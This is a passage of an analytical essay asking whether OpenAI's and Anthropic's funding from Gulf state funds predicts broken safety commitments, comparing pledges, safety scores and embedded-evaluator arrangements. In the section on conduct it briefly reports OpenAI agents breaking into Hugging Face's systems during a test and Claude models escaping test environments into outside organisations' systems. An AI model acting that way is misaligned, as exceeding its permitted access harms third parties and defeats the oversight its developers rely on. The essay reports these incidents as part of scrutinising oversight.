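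Even in its denial, OpenAI accepts that a discussion took place and disputes only how serious it was and what it was for. If the aim had been cooperation between nations, the idea would have been close to what Hedley had just proposed, and it is hard to see why employees would have talked of resigning over it. The plan therefore probably existed in roughly the form The New Yorker describes. It is much less certain how close it came to happening, and nobody has reported that OpenAI approached a government.

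### What a dropped plan shows about leaders and staff

If the report is right, the plan is evidence that some of OpenAI's leaders would consider making a dangerous rivalry worse to raise money. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever ran the laboratory day to day in 2017, while Altman usually came in about once a week. The plan is therefore better evidence about Brockman than about Altman.

Offering the technology to dictatorships would also have been hard to reconcile with the founders' stated goal. In September 2017 Sutskever wrote to Altman and Elon Musk, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI dictatorship", meaning rule by whoever controlled an AI as capable as people. The founders were worried that one of them might become the dictator.

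No government paid, so the plan gave none of them leverage over OpenAI. How much it helps predict OpenAI's future conduct depends mostly on why the executives gave it up. Hedley thinks Altman always cared more about losing staff than about the danger of a war between great powers, though this is one critic's interpretation of his motives. On a more charitable reading, the executives came to see that the plan was wrong and would reject a similar one whatever their employees thought. If they only feared resignations, they would reject it only if employees found out, objected and could afford to leave.

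All three conditions held in 2017. OpenAI's executives described the plan at a company meeting, whereas Google kept Dragonfly from most of its staff for more than a year. OpenAI's researchers had taken pay cuts to work for a non-profit, so its mission was why many of them were there. They could also easily find better-paid work; Google, for example, had offered Sutskever $6 million a year.

By November 2023 the employees' incentives had changed. After the board dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Loyalty played a part, but an investment that would have let many of them cash out shares worth millions of dollars also depended on his reinstatement. The threat worked again, but this time it protected the chief executive from the board that was supposed to oversee him.

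Staff can therefore restrain a company's leaders, but only in the direction the staff want to go. Amodei, Clark and several colleagues had left by then to found Anthropic, and such departures may remove the people most likely to object. The countries plan is good evidence that OpenAI's employees could stop a reckless idea when the organisation was small, but weak evidence that they could do so now.

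### MGX's money and Stargate UAE

OpenAI's present ties to Abu Dhabi are public. In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project in the United States, with MGX among the backers. Four months later it announced plans for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, as WIRED recounts. MGX also co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026, according to The National. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) counts this as MGX's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI.

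OpenAI presents the Abu Dhabi project, Stargate UAE, as a way to help a foreign government build its own AI capability in coordination with the United States. It was the first project under OpenAI for Countries, which OpenAI introduced as a way to spread "democratic AI" and offer an alternative to authoritarian versions of the technology. The reasoning is roughly that governments will get advanced AI from someone, and if American companies refuse to supply it, Chinese ones will. On this view, an American supplier can at least influence how the technology is used, so it does more good by building with such governments than by staying away.

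The first step is plausible. The second is less plausible while Chinese companies can't supply comparable chips in large numbers, because if the US refused, the UAE might end up with less computing power rather than getting it from China. The third depends on what OpenAI can refuse and whether it can tell when the customer breaks the terms. The argument would be much more persuasive if OpenAI published a rule against using its models to monitor Emirati dissidents and let an outsider check compliance.

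Calling the project "democratic" also overstates what it can achieve. A data centre built to American standards may be safer from Chinese spies, but Emiratis still can't vote out their government. OpenAI can be accused of the same inconsistency as Anthropic, because it professes a democratic purpose but chose an absolute monarchy as its first partner. Its defence is that it never ruled out Gulf partners, so it has not had to reverse itself.

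The Emirati government's leverage over OpenAI is a more serious concern. It controls the land, the electricity supply and the law under which the data centre operates, so it could delay permits, ration power or ask for favours. OpenAI's exposure depends on how much of its work it moves there. The Abu Dhabi cluster is planned to have one gigawatt of capacity, compared with a target of ten for Stargate in the United States, so losing it would harm OpenAI but not destroy it. The UAE would also lose a great deal, because it relies on American approval for its chips.

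In a discussion for the legal site Lawfare, Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) treat the earlier countries plan and Altman's dealings in the Gulf together as national security concerns. In both cases OpenAI looked to foreign states for money. But the UAE is an American partner and the US government approved Stargate UAE, whereas the countries plan would have set the United States against China and Russia. The enormous cost of computing is enough to explain Stargate UAE without assuming that OpenAI's leaders still think as Brockman reportedly did in 2017.

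### Anthropic's change of mind about Gulf money

Anthropic's first known decision about money from authoritarian states was to refuse Saudi buyers. CNBC reported in March 2024, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic had ruled them out on national security grounds when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares. A company owned by Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi fund, then bought about $500 million of the shares, more than half of the first batch. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* reports that DAMAC, a private Dubai property group, bought another $50 million.

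Anthropic gave up no money by turning a buyer away, because the proceeds from selling FTX's stake were going to FTX's creditors. But if it could rule out one buyer, it presumably had some say over the others, and it let the Emiratis buy.

It is also unclear which countries' money Anthropic had ruled out. Semafor reports that it had ruled out money from the whole region, in which case it reversed itself when it accepted Emirati and Qatari investment. If it had ruled out only Saudi money, it may have kept to its decision. WIRED noted in 2025 that the company had not said whether its position on Saudi money had changed.

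Amodei explained the change, or at least justified it, in a message to staff in July 2025. Anthropic's spokesperson didn't dispute that the text was genuine, so outsiders know more about his reasoning than about that of almost any other executive who has taken such money. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that without it, staying at the frontier of AI would be substantially harder for Anthropic.

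Two months earlier, Altman had attended a meeting with the Saudi crown prince, but Anthropic's leaders had not. Amodei's message suggests that by July he thought this restraint was harming the company too much to continue.

The Qatar Investment Authority joined Anthropic's $13 billion round that September. Maceda reports in *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise* that the fund confirmed the investment but not the amount. A person familiar with the deal described a commercial motive to Semafor, saying that the fund admired Anthropic's position in business software and regarded large language models as basic infrastructure, like mobile networks (*Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round*, 2025). Neither article gives evidence of a political motive, though a government can have one alongside a commercial motive.

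### Taking capital without placing data centres

In the message, Amodei objected to large training clusters in the Middle East and to selling Nvidia's H20 chips to China, because authoritarian governments could use the "supply chain" of AI to gain military dominance or pressure democracies. He did want "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment" from the Gulf, which would not give investors that power. He also wanted to sell Anthropic's services in the region, as long as the company enforced its usage policy and built no data centres there. Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, also told WIRED that the supply chain for the most advanced models should be on American soil.

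The distinction makes sense because a government can seize a data centre or demand access to it, while owning shares in an AI company doesn't give a shareholder the computing power to train a model. One objection is that a shareholder can buy chips with its profits. Stargate's announced budget of $500 billion for ten gigawatts implies about $50 billion per gigawatt, so MGX's gain of roughly $20 billion on its Anthropic shares would pay for about 0.4 gigawatts of computing.

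But Abu Dhabi was not short of money before it invested in Anthropic. The supply of advanced chips limits its computing power, and extra wealth does little to change that. MGX also plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into American projects. Amodei's distinction therefore holds as a claim about military danger, but it doesn't answer people who object to making the rulers richer, as he conceded.

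He was more worried about the "soft power" of an investor who might contribute to future rounds. He suspected that Anthropic could not raise the largest possible sums without agreeing to some things it opposed. He proposed to see how much it could raise without doing so, "and then hold firm if they ask".

Anthropic appears to have kept that promise so far, since The National does not list it among the American companies involved in AI infrastructure in the UAE. But outsiders don't know whether any Gulf investor has asked for a data centre, so the promise may not have been tested.

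Soft power can also make a company say less without anyone asking it to. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "vociferously" opposed large data centres in the Middle East. Its policy paper of May 2026 concentrates on China. The company may have fallen silent about the Gulf to please its shareholders, or because it lost the argument when Washington approved the projects. An observer could begin to tell which by asking Anthropic whether it still opposes large training clusters in the Gulf and whether it has told the US government so since 2025.

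### How large are the stakes, and do they bring votes?

MGX has become a larger investor in Anthropic than early reports suggested. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) cited unnamed sources in February who said MGX was in talks to provide hundreds of millions of dollars. The round grew to $30 billion, and MGX was one of its co-leads. MGX then joined the $65 billion round in May and bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

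A few hundred million dollars invested in February can't account for most of the $20 billion gain. EnterpriseAM's *MGX is in on Anthropic* puts the May valuation of $965 billion at nearly triple February's, and Anthropic's value rose about another 80% by the close of its first day of trading. Together, those rises are less than a sixfold increase, so even a $900 million investment in February would have gained less than $5 billion. The rest must have come from larger purchases or from shares MGX bought earlier. Varghese reports that MGX already held some shares before February.

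The figure also gives a rough idea of the stake's size. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that the offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. At the first day's closing price of about $97, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion. A stake that has gained $20 billion must be worth at least that much, which is 1.1% of the company.

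Gulf funds' shares in Anthropic bring very little voting power, because the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The shares sold to the public carry one vote each and those of some strategic partners generally carry none, according to International Business Times. If MGX has 1.1% of all the shares and a third of the others don't vote, it has about 0.8% of the votes. There is no sign that any Gulf fund has a board seat or a veto. American rules require a listed company to name only the holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares. In Anthropic's case, a 5% holding would be worth tens of billions of dollars, so a state can own a very valuable stake without being named.

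Outsiders know less about OpenAI. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026 and said that some of the things it wanted to do would probably be easier as a private company. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report that it doesn't plan to list before 2027. Until OpenAI publishes a filing, the public can't check what rights MGX got for its investment.

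| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How has MGX invested? | Repeated funding rounds, and Stargate | Two funding rounds in 2026, the stock-market listing and some earlier shares |
| Can outsiders check its rights? | No | Votes per share, but not its exact holding |
| Is there a large Gulf data centre? | One gigawatt planned in Abu Dhabi | None known |
| Where can it raise more money? | Private investors and lenders | The stock market as well |

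The last row matters most for soft power. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on its prospectus. The listing and a related sale to seven technology companies, including Google and Nvidia, were to bring in about $105 billion more after costs, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Anthropic will still need a lot of money, because it has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power, by thezvi's count. But no single Gulf fund can now do it much harm by declining to invest again.

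OpenAI and Anthropic share an investor, but the UAE probably has more leverage over OpenAI. OpenAI still depends on large private funding rounds, and MGX co-led the latest big one. It would also find a data centre harder to replace than a shareholder.

### The charge of a double standard

To support its charge, The Intercept also quotes a 2024 essay in which Amodei called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate", and points out that the policy paper of May 2026 did not mention the Emirati stake. It cites Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, whose 2020 investigation put MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, at the centre of many hacking and surveillance operations.

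Anthropic's reply that China is the greater threat justifies treating China differently on chips. It doesn't fully answer the charge, because Amodei's 2024 essay gave a second reason, preventing human rights abuses within authoritarian countries. A small state such as the United Arab Emirates can abuse its dissidents as easily as a large one can, even though it can't challenge the United States militarily.

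It is fair to complain that the paper left out MGX's investment, though Anthropic had disclosed it when it announced the February round. Readers of a paper about authoritarian AI would want to know that an authoritarian state owned part of the company that wrote it, and one sentence would have told them. Amodei had expected the criticism. In the message to staff, he put it under the heading "Comms Headaches" and called the outside world "very stupid" for seeing hypocrisy where he saw none. The message gave his reasoning in more detail and more candidly than anything the company said in public.

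The Intercept concludes that Anthropic is as flexible as its competitors. If that is right, observers should give Anthropic less credit for its principles, but they have no reason to rank it below OpenAI, which takes money from the same fund and is building in the same emirate.

### If everyone else does it

Amodei answered the charge of hypocrisy by arguing that it is "perfectly consistent" to advocate that no one be allowed to do something and then to do it reluctantly if that policy fails and everyone else does it. He blamed the lack of a central authority for a race to the bottom, in which companies gain by forming ever closer ties with the Middle East.

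People accept this reasoning in ordinary life when abstaining alone would prevent little of the harm. Someone who wants the city to ban cars from the centre can drive there until it does, because one driver staying at home barely reduces the traffic. But a factory owner who campaigns against child labour can't excuse employing children by saying that other factories do, because he harms each child he employs.

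The argument needs several premises:

- Everyone would be better off if nobody did the thing.
- Others are already doing it, and the company tried in earnest to stop them.
- Once others do it, the company's own participation adds little harm.
- Abstaining alone would cost the company more than that harm is worth.

The same values can lead a company first to refuse Gulf money and then to accept it, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. While its rivals refuse the money, the company might gain 2 by taking it but do harm worth 3, because the first to accept ends the shared refusal, so it should refuse. Once the rivals have accepted, the money might be worth 4 to the company, since it would fall behind without it, and the added harm might fall to 1, since the fund can invest in the rivals anyway, so it should accept. It can still sincerely want a ban, because when everyone takes the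 money, nobody gains an advantage and the harm remains.

If the money had been worth more than the harm from the start, the company would have accepted it regardless of what its rivals did, so citing their behaviour would be an excuse.

Anthropic's case easily meets the first half of the second premise, because MGX already had stakes in OpenAI and xAI when Amodei wrote. It fits the second half less well. Amodei said Anthropic had campaigned against large data centres in the Middle East, but Anthropic then took Middle Eastern capital, which it had not asked to have banned. In one way this helps Amodei, since taking the money was less dangerous than building the data centres. But it also means that his formula doesn't quite describe what happened, because Anthropic used its rivals' data centres as a reason to drop its own reluctance about money.

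The third premise is half true. If Anthropic had refused, MGX could have bought other technology shares, so the refusal might have done little to keep the rulers poorer. But MGX has soft power over Anthropic only because Anthropic let it in, and that influence is no smaller because OpenAI did the same. On this point Anthropic is more like the factory owner than the driver.

The fourth premise was easier to believe in July 2025 than it is now. At the end of June 2026 Anthropic still held most of the $141 billion it had raised. It may have needed the reserves to win suppliers' confidence, but it could probably have managed without the Gulf's share. When it went public, investors wanted nearly seven times as many shares as were available, so it had no pressing need to sell more to MGX. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Anthropic would give existing backers priority. Refusing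 to sell to MGX at that stage would still have achieved little, because MGX could have bought shares on the open market the next morning.

OpenAI could not use the argument to defend Stargate UAE, because it never campaigned for a ban on Gulf data centres. It claims the project is good, whereas Amodei claims only that Anthropic's choice was the least bad one available. His position is more candid, but it has a drawback that OpenAI's doesn't.

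A company's promise to refrain from something matters most when its rivals are not refraining. If the company believes that its rivals' conduct can release it from the promise, that is also when it is least likely to keep the promise. Suppose there is a 60% chance that rivals hold back, in which case the company always keeps its promise, and that it keeps the promise only 20% of the time if they don't. The overall chance that it keeps the promise is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 68%, but the chance is only 20% when rivals press ahead, which is the case the promise was meant for.

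Anthropic has applied the same reasoning to safety. According to thezvi, its prospectus makes clear that it will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow the development of its models only if the rest of the industry does too. That position is open and perhaps sensible. A company that holds it may strongly support binding rules, but outsiders should not count on it to stop alone.

Anthropic doesn't apply the argument to everything. It kept its limits on US government use and its ban on Chinese-controlled customers despite losing revenue. A reader who wants to know which of its promises are conditional has to ask before the company comes under pressure to break them, and the line against Gulf data centres is a good one to ask about first. Amodei promised to hold firm on it, but in the same message he wrote that most other companies seemed to regard moving their largest training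 runs to the Gulf as "fine". By his own argument, that could one day be a reason for Anthropic to do it too.

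## Do ties tell us whether safety commitments will be kept?

If ties to authoritarian states predicted broken safety commitments, developers with such ties would have a worse record than developers without them. Nobody can make that comparison properly, because almost every leading developer has ties and most have also gone back on a commitment. Competition explains these reversals better than foreign investors do. A developer's conduct is more informative than its ties.

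### Seven developers compared

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence up to June 3, 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), each in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across areas.

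The table lists seven of those scores alongside the companies' ties and their record on particular commitments. One of these commitments is the promise 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish, by February 2025, a framework for handling severe risks.

| Developer | Ties | Score | Record on commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority own shares | 2.66 (C+) | Removed its pledge to pause |
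| OpenAI | MGX owns shares; data centre planned in Abu Dhabi | 2.28 (C) | Reportedly fell short on computing power for alignment |
| Google DeepMind | Google's past censored search in China; AI hub with the Saudi sovereign wealth fund | 2.01 (C) | Dropped its pause commitments |
| Meta | Tried to enter China; sells advertising to Chinese companies | 1.32 (D+) | Weakened its pause commitment |
| Z.ai | Founded in China; denies US allegations of military links | 0.88 (D−) | Signed at Seoul, but has published no framework |
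| xAI | MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority own shares; data centre planned in Saudi Arabia | 0.65 (F) | Missed its own 2025 deadline for a final framework |
| DeepSeek | Founded in China; faces US allegations of military links | 0.47 (F) | Has published no framework |

The allegations of military links come from the US government, which treats China as a rival. The Future of Life Institute reports denials from Z.ai and from Alibaba, which faces similar allegations, but none from DeepSeek. Military work would not set the Chinese companies apart anyway, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped their own bans on it between 2024 and 2026.

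A low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company has broken its promises. DeepSeek has made few commitments that it could break, while Anthropic has the highest score even though one reviewer thought its retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute also relies mainly on what companies publish and can't verify their claims. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the approach penalises open models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

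Jennifer Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring whether companies keep their word. In 2025 they used public evidence to score 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments made to the White House. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may protect their weights well but have reasons not to explain how.

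The Seoul promise is a fairer test than most because companies from several countries made it at the same time, with the same deadline. G42, which a senior Emirati official controls, published its framework in February 2025. Mistral, a signatory from a democracy, had no published framework that the Future of Life Institute could find in 2026. Publishing a document takes little effort, so this is weak evidence that G42 is reliable, but it is the opposite of what a critic of authoritarian ties would have predicted.

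### Too few companies, too little variation

All seven companies in the table have ties, even Mistral, which is a partner of MGX in a data-centre campus near Paris. Without a group of similar developers that have no ties, we can't tell whether ties make broken commitments more likely.

A critic could compare strong ties with weak ones instead. Imagine six companies, three with strong ties and three without, of which three break their commitments. The number of possible sets of three offenders is:

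(6 × 5 × 4) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

If ties made no difference, each of the 20 possible sets of three offenders would be equally likely. Only one of those sets consists of the three companies with strong ties, so a perfect match would arise by chance 5% of the time. Ten of the sets include at least two companies with strong ties, so that result would arise by chance half the time.

The perfect match is weaker evidence if the critic chose the definition of a strong tie after seeing which companies broke their promises. A strong tie could mean state shareholders, a data centre abroad, sales to a dictatorship or a founder's old job. With five independent definitions, each with a 5% chance of a perfect match, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. More companies would help, but a large gap could still be due to chance. If seven of ten companies with strong ties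 broke their commitments and three of ten without them did, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

These calculations also treat each company's decision as independent, but AI developers watch one another closely. If one company weakens its policy and three others follow, the four changes are closer to one event than to four.

The scores show no clear pattern. Gulf state funds have bought shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which came first, second and seventh. These three average about 1.9, compared with about 1.7 for Google DeepMind and Meta. The best support for a link is that the three Chinese developers all scored below 0.9, but xAI scored lower than two of them and Mistral lower than all three. Chinese companies work under binding national rules and publish fewer policies of their own, which makes them harder to grade by Western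 disclosure practices. The institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this problem.

### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI much more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over the next four years.

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests.

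OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. When American senators asked about the promise that summer, the company replied that it had always meant the 20% for safety work across the company, not for one team. That is a loose reading of an announcement about aligning "superintelligence", since such work can also include filtering a chatbot's answers.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and its total has since grown to 1,000, the promised 20 units would be only 2% of the total. In 2024, Sam Altman restated the promise as at least 20% of the company's computing resources, which could mean 200 units in this example, but for a much wider range of work. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to check either version.

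Foreign leverage can't explain the shortfall the team reported, because MGX first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, five months after the team had gone. The shortfall is much better evidence of how OpenAI treats safety commitments than the "countries plan" of 2017, because it directly involves such a commitment. A critic could say that both suggest leaders who put growth first.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

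Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic now says it would consider a delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead, and that stopping alone wouldn't help anyone. This argument has some merit, because if the most careful developer stops and the others don't, the less careful ones will set the pace. Amodei had reasoned the same way about Gulf money in a message to staff seven months earlier, so anyone who had read it had some warning that the pledge might not last.

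Anthropic changed its policy openly, which is better than keeping the pledge on paper and ignoring it. But people who had relied on the pledge can no longer do so. The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company reverse the change.

MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in the same month. The timing is notable, but any investor in a fast-growing company might dislike a promise to stop, including the American investors in the same round. To blame MGX in particular, a critic would need evidence that it raised the subject.

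### What explains the retreats?

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. Competition is the explanation that fits the most cases. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic's new policy has a similar condition. Google and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from their own profits, yet they also weakened or voided their pledges, so a company can do this without depending on Gulf investors.

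Companies have a motive to blame their rivals, because it sounds better than admitting that a promise had become too expensive. The two explanations are hard to separate, because computing power spent on safety research is unavailable for products, and that matters more when a competitor is about to release a better one. Cost seems to have been decisive for OpenAI's 20% pledge, since the company could have supplied the computing power without stopping any of its work.

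Government pressure explains other changes better. Companies dropped bans on military work after demand grew from armed forces, especially the US military. But the US government hasn't always pushed for fewer safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, in June 2026 the Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model, within days of the model's release.

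Foreign investors may contribute indirectly to companies' retreat from their safety commitments. Gulf funds have helped pay for the race that the companies cite as their reason for retreating, but so have American technology companies and pension savers. This is a reason to worry about the total amount of money entering the industry, wherever it comes from.

The strongest evidence for the critics would be a case in which a foreign government asked a developer to weaken a safety measure and the developer agreed. Neither Kaplan nor OpenAI mentioned such a case in their explanations, but a company would be unlikely to disclose one. Facebook's concession to Vietnam shows that a state can change a technology company's policy by threatening its business. But that concession concerned censorship, and Vietnam controlled the network that Facebook needed. A shareholder with 1% of a company cannot make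 a comparable threat. The Emirati government could make one against OpenAI once the Abu Dhabi data centre is running, so an observer should examine that relationship first.

### Evidence from conduct

Developers now have enough of a record for an observer to judge some of their conduct directly.

Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its models, the clearest case of a leading developer keeping a commitment at a financial cost. But enforcing limits on use also requires knowing what customers do with the model. The Future of Life Institute recounts that when reporters asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's limits because a person had made the final decision.

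Disclosure of accidents is harder to interpret. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic has disclosed that Claude models escaped from test environments and entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Ranking companies by the number of incidents they report rewards those that report least. Evidence that a company had hidden incidents would be much more damaging. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". The case may establish what happened in the other incidents and what OpenAI told the public about them.

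Outside audits can test a company's own account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's policy seemed to have been crossed (quoted in thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

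This evidence concerns whether a company is applying its own rules to its own models, which ties can't show. It is still incomplete. METR disclosed in a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands against its policy.

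Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of its reasoning, though that is better than taking Anthropic's. Anthropic also deserves credit for letting METR publish an unwelcome conclusion while Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Amodei promised to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic with access like that of employees. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. If they keep these promises, outsiders will be able to check many of the companies' other promises. A company with something to hide would also lose more by giving evaluators this access.

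Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI announced its arrangements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations that study AI safety: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

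| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, data and systems for each project |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it hasn't approved |
| Publishing | No prior approval, but Anthropic can redact certain categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
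| Scope | Models, incidents and safety practices | Particular questions about alignment and monitoring |

Anthropic has largely done what it promised in the case of one evaluator, METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware and office space. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that they can say publicly what Anthropic made them remove and whether they agree. METR's November reports came from earlier work, so they don't show how well the new arrangement works.

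Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News. Accenture, a consultancy, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic pays Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide.

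OpenAI has carried out less of its promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. METR's first assessment covers a single training run. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. None of the four projects examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and promises, as thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out, and this is the most important gap for anyone interested in commitments.

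Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the assessors' published terms support much of the criticism. The terms also contain real protections, as Apollo can explain the limits of its work and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

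In October OpenAI also fired three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but staff who have seen colleagues lose their jobs may be less willing to talk to evaluators.

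Of the two companies, OpenAI has the stronger tie to Abu Dhabi, through the planned data centre, and has done less to keep this promise. This is weak evidence that ties affect whether promises are kept, because with only two companies there would be an even chance of seeing this pattern if ties made no difference.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, made a weaker promise. With Anthropic and OpenAI, they signed a voluntary White House accord in September to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December all six agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027. Outsiders can easily check whether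 a company has hired an auditor, but they will also need to ask what the auditor can see and publish.
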